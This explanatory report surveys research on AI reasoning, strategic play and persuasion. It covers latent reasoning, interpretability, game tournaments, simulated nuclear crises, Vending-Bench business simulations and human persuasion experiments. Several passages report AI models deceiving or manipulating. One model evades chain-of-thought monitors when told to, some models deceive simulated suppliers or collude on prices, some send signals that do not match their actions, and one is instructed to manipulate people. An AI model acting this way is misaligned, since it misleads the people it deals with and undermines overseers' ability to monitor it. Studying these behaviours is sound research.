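| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

With 20 or 50 attempts per question, the difference between 70 and 62 percent could be due to chance, but the overall decline could not. Subramani had just made up the questions, so Astra is very unlikely to have memorized the answers. It must have combined facts internally on at least some of them, though it may have used a shortcut to skip a step on others.

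*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without written steps between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same method gave GPT-5.5 a horizon of 3 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra would be ahead of that forecast even at 8 minutes, the low end of its estimated range.

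The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail long tasks. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so there were too few difficult tasks to show where its success rate drops. A curve fitted to the short-answer results gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. A reader objected that nothing in the data justified the assumption, and the researchers agreed that they need real tasks of that length.

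The raw scores do not depend on it. Without written steps, Astra solved 77 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 39 percent. On a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Astra solved 55 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 1 percent. But Astra failed some of Subramani's questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. Human working time is evidently a poor guide to which problems are hard for a model that cannot write anything down.

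Researchers do not know how Astra does this. Reports describe it as a looped transformer, which sends its internal results through some of the same layers more than once before it writes a token. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats the design as a rumor and questions whether looping is related to hidden reasoning. Subramani thinks looping may give a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. He reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, but that explanation does not identify a mechanism.

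METR's scratchpad argument is weaker for such a model, because the model can solve more problems without the scratchpad. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra could evade software that monitors its chain of thought, mostly in tests where researchers told it to try. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

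### Tracing activity inside a model

Even when a model doesn't write out its reasoning, there is evidence of how it reached its answer in its internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A single number usually means little to a person, so interpretability researchers look for patterns across many numbers that correspond to a concept, such as Texas. They call these patterns features. They then strengthen, suppress or replace a feature and run the model again. If the answer changes as expected, the feature probably helped cause the original answer.

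In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal computation using parts that are easier to interpret, then used this network to map which features influenced which others.

In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". They also found some direct influence from "Dallas" and "capital" on the answer, as a memorized link would produce. But when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not produce. The model was therefore using the state as an intermediate step.

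The second example was 36 + 59. One pathway in the model estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit from 6 + 9, which ends in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the only number that fits both results is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15 and carry the 1 to the tens column.

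The model's explanation describes a valid way to add, but the researchers found that the model used a different one. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from human writing but had to develop its own way of adding during training. People also misreport their own thinking, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. A false account is therefore a good reason to distrust the model's description of its method, but it is not evidence that the model did no reasoning.

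The addition example also shows that recall and procedure can overlap. The model seems to have memorized that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as most adults have. But the same components were active in unrelated text, such as when the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. The memorized fact was therefore a reusable part of a method rather than a stored answer to one question.

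Not every learned fact can be combined in this way. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts, so that no document could have contained the combined answer. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. So a model can know two facts and be capable of two-step inference, yet still fail to combine them. How it learned the facts must matter, perhaps how often and in how many contexts they appeared in training.

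The 2025 method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The second network copied the model imperfectly, so some of the mechanisms it revealed might not exist in the model itself. The introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the team publishes its work, still includes the statement about language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

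Later work has extended the approach. In October 2025, the team reported evidence that models can detect some of their own internal states, which suggests that their accounts of themselves are not always invented. Anthropic has since trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and has described a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from its output. Such translations are easier to use than a map of features but, like a chain of thought, they can be fluent and still wrong. Changing the internal activity and observing the effect remains the better test.

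Some researchers have also scaled back their goal of explaining models completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models in favor of methods it could test on practical safety problems. Anthropic increasingly uses its interpretability methods on real models, partly to detect unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning. For now, internal evidence can establish how a model reached some particular answers, but not how models reason in general.

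### What reinforcement learning adds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the training behind reasoning models gives them new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They compared base models with versions of the same models that had received this training. They used pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, because a base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts already has the ability to solve it.

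Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model has a 10 percent chance of solving each one on any attempt. After training, the model has a 60 percent chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 42% |
| 4 | 34% | 68% |
| 12 | 72% | 70% |
| 128 | almost 100% | 70% |

The trained model is four times as good on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 12 attempts and eventually solves every problem. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256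 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same result. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the problems that the models rarely got right. The base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 clear cases from the examination. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

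The training method helps explain the result, since a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets eight attempts during training, the chance that any of them succeeds is less than 1 percent. Yue and colleagues contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. In their tests, distillation did raise pass@*k* at large *k*.

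*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents a modified training method that uses pass@*k* to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from three families. But since the teacher supplies some of the new reasoning, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation and does not show that reinforcement learning can produce both gains alone.

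Two replies from 2025 challenge the original claim more directly. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It then solved some problems that its base model had failed in every attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that standard, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model even at large *k*. This conflicts with what Yue and colleagues found when they checked solutions by hand, but they checked only a few dozen problems.

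Yue and colleagues appear to be right about the models they tested, but they left open whether much more training would change the result. AI companies have since used far more training than those academic experiments did, so the finding is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or the systems that produced the proofs of 2026.

The distinction between gaining a new ability and using an existing one more reliably also matters less for long problems. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, the chance rises to 36 percent. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now complete a proof that was practically impossible for it before.

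### What counts as reasoning

Hinton argues that models genuinely reason because of what prediction requires. On *60 Minutes* in October 2023, he said that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences". He illustrated this with a riddle about repainting rooms, which GPT-4 solved while pointing out a complication he had missed. He also said that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". This forecast is nearly impossible to score in 2028 because he said only "may well".

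In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus replied that a large enough database could predict words fairly well by finding the most similar sentence. He granted that language models do more than look things up, but said good prediction does not prove understanding. For Marcus, intelligence requires reasoning flexibly and reliably about unfamiliar things. He cited a model that knew the name of Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not identify her son. He also admitted that the dispute is "partly definitional".

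Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, puts more weight on whether a model has grasped the right concept. In 2025 she and several colleagues gave models puzzles similar to ARC's and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the answer. Some models matched people's accuracy when the puzzles came as text, but their rules relied on superficial features much more often than people's did. When the puzzles came as images, the models often stated the right rule but failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated their grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images. These results call for caution, though, because the evidence from addition suggests that a model's stated rule may not be the one it used.

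Others see reasoning and pattern-matching as two ends of a scale. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had models decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same procedure works for every message, but GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26 to 70 percent depending on how probable the decoded text was. Accuracy also fell when decoding took more steps, as it would for someone following the procedure with occasional mistakes. The researchers concluded that the models relied on both memorization and a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning.

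Experiments can settle much of the disagreement about how models reach their answers. The Dallas experiment showed whether a model used an intermediate step, at least for one question. Larger training runs could show whether reinforcement learning alone lets a model solve problems that its base model never solves in any feasible number of attempts. Researchers can also measure how quickly accuracy falls as problems become less familiar, and compare the decline with people's. The proofs of 2026 have already greatly weakened Marcus's objection about unfamiliar problems, although his demand for reliability still applies.

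No experiment can determine how reliable a procedure must be before it counts as reasoning, or whether a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts already has the ability to solve it. Hinton and Marcus could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the word "understand". These questions of definition matter more for the claim that AI reasons than for the claim that it has got better at reasoning. Someone who calls Gemini 3 Pro's two-step answers sophisticated pattern-matching still has to explain why it gets 60 percent of them right when GPT-4 got fewer than 10 percent.

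## Measuring strategic skill in games and simulated conflicts

In a strategic problem, other agents respond to what a model does, whereas a mathematics problem stays the same while the model works on it. A model that is good at one kind of problem may not be good at the other, so results on proofs and exams aren't enough to tell whether AI has become better at outmaneuvering people or other machines. Researchers test for strategic skill in games, simulated businesses and simulated wars.

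### What a test of strategy has to isolate

A good strategist has to predict other players, plan several moves ahead, adapt to a particular opponent, and act sensibly without knowing everything the others know. Few games test all of these skills equally. Chess mostly tests planning, since both players can see the whole board. Rock-paper-scissors needs no planning, but a player who notices that an opponent favors rock can exploit the habit. Poker and the party game Werewolf test how players act on incomplete information, since poker players can't see each other's cards and most Werewolf players don't know who is on which side.

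In game theory, a payoff is the value a player gets from an outcome. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random with equal probability. Nobody can exploit a player who does this, but that player also gains nothing, on average, against an opponent who always plays rock. A model could therefore do well on a test of equilibrium play and badly on a test of adapting to opponents.

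### When cooperation pays

The prisoner's dilemma can test whether a player responds to incentives. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

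Repeating the game can change this, because a player who is betrayed can retaliate. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *d* of another one, and that the opponent cooperates until betrayed and then defects forever. The expected totals are:

- Always cooperate: 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)
- Betray at once: 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

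| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Betray at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 |

A strategic player should cooperate with this opponent in the first two rows and defect in the last. The threshold depends on the opponent. Against tit for tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move, it rises to two thirds, because a player can defect for 5 points, accept 0 in the next round to restore cooperation, and then defect again. Against someone who chooses at random, defecting is always better.

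### Language models in repeated games

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments between language models and ten standard strategies, varying the chance that a match would end. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions. For each decision, a model received the payoffs, the match history and the chance of the match ending, then wrote a short rationale and chose a move. After each of a tournament's five phases, strategies that scored well gained places in the population of 24 players, and those that scored poorly lost places.

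| Chance of another round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behavior changed on the correct side of the threshold, and it ended with 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o-mini cooperated even more when fewer rounds lay ahead, and it had died out by the third phase.

The contrast is large, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and GPT-4o-mini made just 194 decisions in the short matches before it disappeared. The prisoner's dilemma is also so famous that a model could recall advice about it. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorized answers are of little use against random players and unfamiliar AI opponents in matches of uncertain length. However, textbooks teach that players should defect when a match is likely to end soon, so Gemini may have recalled this rule and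 recognized that it applied. GPT-4o-mini presumably encountered the same rule in training but did not use it.

One of Gemini's mistakes suggests that its written reasoning affected its choices. In a match with a 0.25 chance of another round, it calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of the correct 1.33 and decided to cooperate. Cooperation would have been reasonable if the chance had been 0.75, which gives an expected length of four rounds.

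Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested older models on a wider range of games. Five models, including GPT-4, played 1,224 ten-round matches across 144 types of game in which two players each have two options. GPT-4 earned 87 percent of the highest possible score in games like the prisoner's dilemma, and 80 percent in games where both players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones.

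In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the match after a single betrayal, even if the other player cooperated from then on. When both players know that the match has ten rounds, the equilibrium is to defect in every round. Nobody can punish a betrayal in round ten, so both should defect then, which leaves no reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the start. But GPT-4 doesn't seem to have followed this argument, because it behaved no differently in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance that the match would continue.

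GPT-4 did poorly in a game about a couple choosing between football and ballet. Each player gets nothing if they choose different events. If they choose the same one, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People often solve this by taking turns. When its partner alternated between the two events, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite and averaged 5 points a round, instead of the 8.5 it would have earned by taking turns.

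The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move. From the fifth round it predicted the alternation correctly, but it did not use the pattern to choose its own moves. When they told it to make a prediction before choosing, it began to take turns. This prompt also improved coordination in an experiment with 195 people. GPT-4 also became more forgiving in the prisoner's dilemma when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

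A few words of instruction could thus change the "strategy" a model seemed to have. The researchers also limited each answer to a single token, which left no room for a chain of thought. Reasoning models can work through a prediction before they move, so GPT-4's failure is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who co-wrote the tournament study, next tested models in a more complicated conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

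On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next action. It then announced an intention, called a signal, and privately chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides acted at the same time. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also had a deadline.

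| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games, and its rivals took advantage. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won most of its games. The games are too few to rank the models reliably. Claude won 8 of 12 overall, but a player with an even chance of winning each game would do at least that well about 19 percent of the time. The change in GPT-5.2 is harder to attribute to chance. If its six losses had fallen at random among its 12 games, it would have lost all four open-ended games only about 3 percent of the time. But the games with deadlines also involved different crises, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

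All three models escalated readily. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, and 76 percent reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases began as lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2, which the simulation raised to the maximum under a rule that imitates accidents. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

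The scoring rule may explain much of this. A player who makes a concession while the rival advances loses territory, and matching the rival's escalation prevents that loss. A model told to win such a game has good reason to escalate, and its losses are not real. Human leaders in a real crisis would also weigh deaths, which the score doesn't count.

The roles may have contributed to the models' shared readiness to use nuclear weapons. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 and described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Gemini's remarks about using its reputation for unpredictability as a tool partly repeat that description. Payne replies that the models played both roles and kept their distinctive styles in each. This is good evidence that the differences between models came from the models, but it does not show how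 much of their shared readiness came from the instructions.

People playing the same game would be a better comparison. Payne cites a separate experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's framing strongly affected the models' behavior.

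Payne also concludes that the models practiced deliberate deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of cases at middle levels and 60 percent at high levels. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. These gaps are systematic, and a leader who relied on Claude's early honesty would have been misled later.

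The evidence of intent is less convincing. Payne quotes Claude as acknowledging the strategy, but in the quoted passage Claude says it is escalating above the move it expects from its opponent, which is different from exceeding its own signal. Another example is GPT-5.2's surprise attack on the last turn of a game against Gemini. GPT-5.2 had signaled the same nuclear campaign it chose, and the accident rule turned that campaign into all-out war.

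It is also unclear what the signals could achieve, because Payne describes them in one appendix as communication within a turn and in another as visible to the rival only on the next turn. If the second description is correct, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not mislead the rival about the move it accompanied.

The models' predictions are better evidence of skill, because Payne could check them against what happened. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts of its rival's action were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that reaches 1,000 at all-out war. In games with deadlines, the models sometimes identified a danger and then disregarded it. Before the final turn of one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, then predicted another threat. In the football game, GPT-4 had also made correct predictions but failed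 to act on them.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Specialized programs mastered some strategic games long before general language models could play them well. Chess programs have been stronger than the best people for decades. In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Cicero combined a language model with separate software for strategic reasoning. Meta built it only for Diplomacy, so its success is weak evidence of strategic skill in a general model such as GPT-6 Astra.

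Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, opened its Game Arena in 2025 to compare general models, starting with chess. According to the launch announcement quoted in Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, the models were then playing "not very well." They received the game as text and had no tools. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament and that nothing checked whether a move was legal before a model played it. A model with a good plan could therefore lose because it had lost track of the pieces.

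Leaderboards for such games usually rely on Elo ratings, which estimate skill from wins and losses. If player A has a rating of *R*ᴀ and player B has *R*ʙ, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give 50 percent, a lead of 200 points gives 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. After each game, a player's rating rises if the result was better than expected and falls if it was worse.

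An accurate rating requires many games. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches between every pair of models, while Chessdom reports more than 40 for the first ranking. If two models are equally good and never draw, chance alone will typically put one model's win rate between 35 and 65 percent over 40 games. A 65 percent win rate would look like an Elo lead of about 110 points. Over 100 games, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 percent.

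Measuring skill in poker takes far more games because of the luck of the deal. Suppose a player wins an average of one tenth of the standard opening bet per hand, with a standard deviation of ten opening bets per hand. It would take about 38,000 hands for the player's advantage to exceed the usual 95 percent margin of error. Organizers can reduce this number by dealing the same cards again with the players' seats swapped.

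Poker also shows how to handle hidden information well. Suppose a player bets $100 into a pot that already holds $100. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, and so breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should always call if the player bluffs more often than that, and always fold if the player bluffs less often, so the equilibrium is to bluff on one bet in three. Against someone who calls every bet, though, the best plan is never to bluff, and only a player who has studied that opponent will know this.

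Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced in February 2026 that the platform was adding two-player poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, a hidden minority tries to avoid detection while the players talk and vote on whom to remove. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in January. Google says they spotted contradictions between what players said and how they voted. Google developed both models and owns the platform, but the ratings are based on game results, which leave less room for favorable judgment than grading the quality of an argument would.

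By November, Google DeepMind and Kaggle were comparing models on ten games, including board games, games with hidden information and social games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes how the system spends most of its matches on pairs of models whose order is still in doubt. This took about 62 percent fewer games than a full schedule would have. The system also gives each game equal influence on the overall ranking, since quick games would otherwise dominate. A separate profile records which skills each game tests, so readers can trace an overall lead to, for example, planning or social reasoning.

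Most opponents in these rankings are other language models. If every model improves by the same amount, their Elo ratings can stay the same. If they all share a weakness, none will exploit it in the others, and a human player might still beat them all. To measure progress over several years, organizers would have to keep some old models or fixed programs in the contest as reference points.

### Running a business against rivals

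Business simulations measure results in dollars, which avoids the problem of relative ratings. The original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine over very long periods, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in an irrelevant loop. These failures did not depend on when the model's available memory filled up.

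The safety-testing company Andon Labs later made the simulation harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version adds delayed deliveries and suppliers who try to take advantage of the model. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, with an average of $15,515 over five runs. The best models no longer lose track of the task as early ones did, but the designers estimate that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

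Much of this test is bookkeeping, and only the bargaining with suppliers is strategic in a strict sense. A second version, Vending-Bench Arena, has several models compete at the same location. In one game, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This is the prisoner's dilemma again, since all the sellers gain from high prices but each gains more by undercutting the rest.

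By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion among the next set of models in four arena games, of which GPT-6 Sol won three. However, all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Deceiving a simulated supplier can be profitable in a game without courts or a lasting reputation, so these results don't establish how the models would treat real suppliers.

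Andon Labs has also given models real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which asks them to invent businesses and compete for profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from November 30, 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent so little. The losses are unsurprising, since few human founders make a profit in their first three days. But real customers have to find a shop before they can buy from it, whereas simulated customers buy according to a program's formula.

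### Whether strategic skill has beaten expectations

Vending-Bench 2 comes closest to a fixed test of successive models. Andon Labs has run it on at least two versions of several model families.

| Model family | Average final balance, oldest version first |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | $10,937 (4.7), $11,182 (5), $9,235 (5.5) |
| GPT Sol | $9,619 (5.6), $14,428 (6) |
| Grok | $9,047 (4.6), $10,537 (4.7) |

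GPT Sol's average rose by half in one generation, while Claude Opus made no clear progress. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Claude Opus 5, which is larger than the gap between it and either of its neighbors in the table. Each average comes from only five or six runs. The table is evidence that some models have become better at running this business, but it has too few entries and too much noise to establish a rate of improvement, let alone detect acceleration.

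Payne and Alloui-Cros ran two of their prisoner's dilemma tournament conditions with both older and newer models. When the chance of another round was 0.75, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 47 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 77 percent. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 80 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 87 percent with GPT-4o-mini. The newer models also scored more points per move. However, only the newer models faced the 0.25 condition, so the tournaments cannot show whether models had become more sensitive to the chance of further rounds.

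Neither series came with a forecast that could be scored. Payne and Alloui-Cros wrote that they "anticipate better performance" as models grow, but gave no number or date. Steinhardt's contests and the AI Digest survey included no questions about these games or simulations. Cotra forecast results for two games, *Pokémon* and *Slay the Spire 2*, but both pit the player against a fixed program that doesn't learn to anticipate the player's moves. The claim that strategic skill has advanced faster than expected is therefore untested. Testing it would require something like a published probability that the best Vending-Bench 2 balance will pass $30,000 by the end of 2027, with the simulation's rules unchanged until then.

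## Measuring persuasion, manipulation and deception

The suppliers that models deceived in Vending-Bench were simulated, so those results do not show whether a model can change a real person's mind. Persuasion experiments test this on human subjects. In most of them, researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, randomly assign them to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or neither, and then ask again. Some researchers also follow up weeks or months later.

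### From before-and-after answers to an effect

Suppose the statement is "The city should ban cars from its center", and people rate their agreement from 0 to 100. The averages below are invented.

| Group | Before | Just after | Five months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 40 | 53 | 46 |
| Human persuader | 40 | 48 | 44 |
| Chat on a neutral subject | 41 | 43 | 43 |

The AI group moved 13 points, but the control group moved 2 points without hearing any argument, perhaps because the first question made people think about the issue. Subtracting those 2 points gives an effect of 11 points for the AI and 6 for the human persuaders, whose group moved 8. Five months later the AI's effect is 4 points (6 − 2), a little over a third of the original.

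Researchers usually report these effects in percentage points. An 11-point effect is an average: everyone may have moved 11 points, or one person in five may have moved 55 while the rest did not move. It does not mean that 11 percent of people changed sides.

Measuring small differences takes many participants because individual responses vary widely. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 500 people, the 95 percent margin on the difference between two groups is 1.96 × 25 × √(2/500), or about 3.1 points. That is precise enough to distinguish the AI from the human persuaders in this example. Comparing two AI models with a margin of 1 point would take about 4,800 people per group.

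### Why a persuasion score does not measure manipulation

Two chatbots could each raise support for the car ban by 11 points, one by giving accurate figures on air pollution and the other by inventing a poll and falsely warning that the consultation closes tonight. Their persuasion scores would be identical, but only the second chatbot would have manipulated anyone. To detect the difference, researchers also have to examine what the chatbots said.

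Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied manipulation for Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They count an attempt to influence someone as manipulation only if it deliberately tries to get around the person's ability to reason. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer participants on a public policy, an investment or a choice of food supplement.

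Two groups talked to models that had a hidden goal. One model was instructed to use manipulative techniques, and the other was instructed not to deceive people or invent information. The control group read one-sided information cards.

Another language model then checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of Gemini's responses when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it was not.

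On policy topics, the model that gave over three times as many manipulative responses was not significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behavior. In finance and health, instructions to manipulate increased some kinds of belief change but not others.

People changed their minds less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when Gemini maligned another group. These correlations don't prove that guilt backfires, since a model may use it only when someone is already resisting. The experiments show how often Gemini attempted manipulation and how often people changed their minds, but they can't show how many did so because of the manipulation.

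### AI against human persuaders

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

When GPT-4 had personal information about participants, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive opponent 64 percent of the time (1.81/2.81). Without the personal information, its advantage was not statistically significant.

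In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew their conclusion that personalization had made GPT-4 more persuasive, after finding a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal information has a *p*-value of 0.07, not 0.04, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The estimated gain in persuasiveness is still large, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

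In most conditions, participants also became more attached to the side they had been assigned to argue. A more persuasive opponent may therefore have only limited this effect, and the experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, because opinions can't be marked against an answer key. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were promoting. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

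| Persuader | Quiz takers' accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 points when it argued for wrong answers, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders did.

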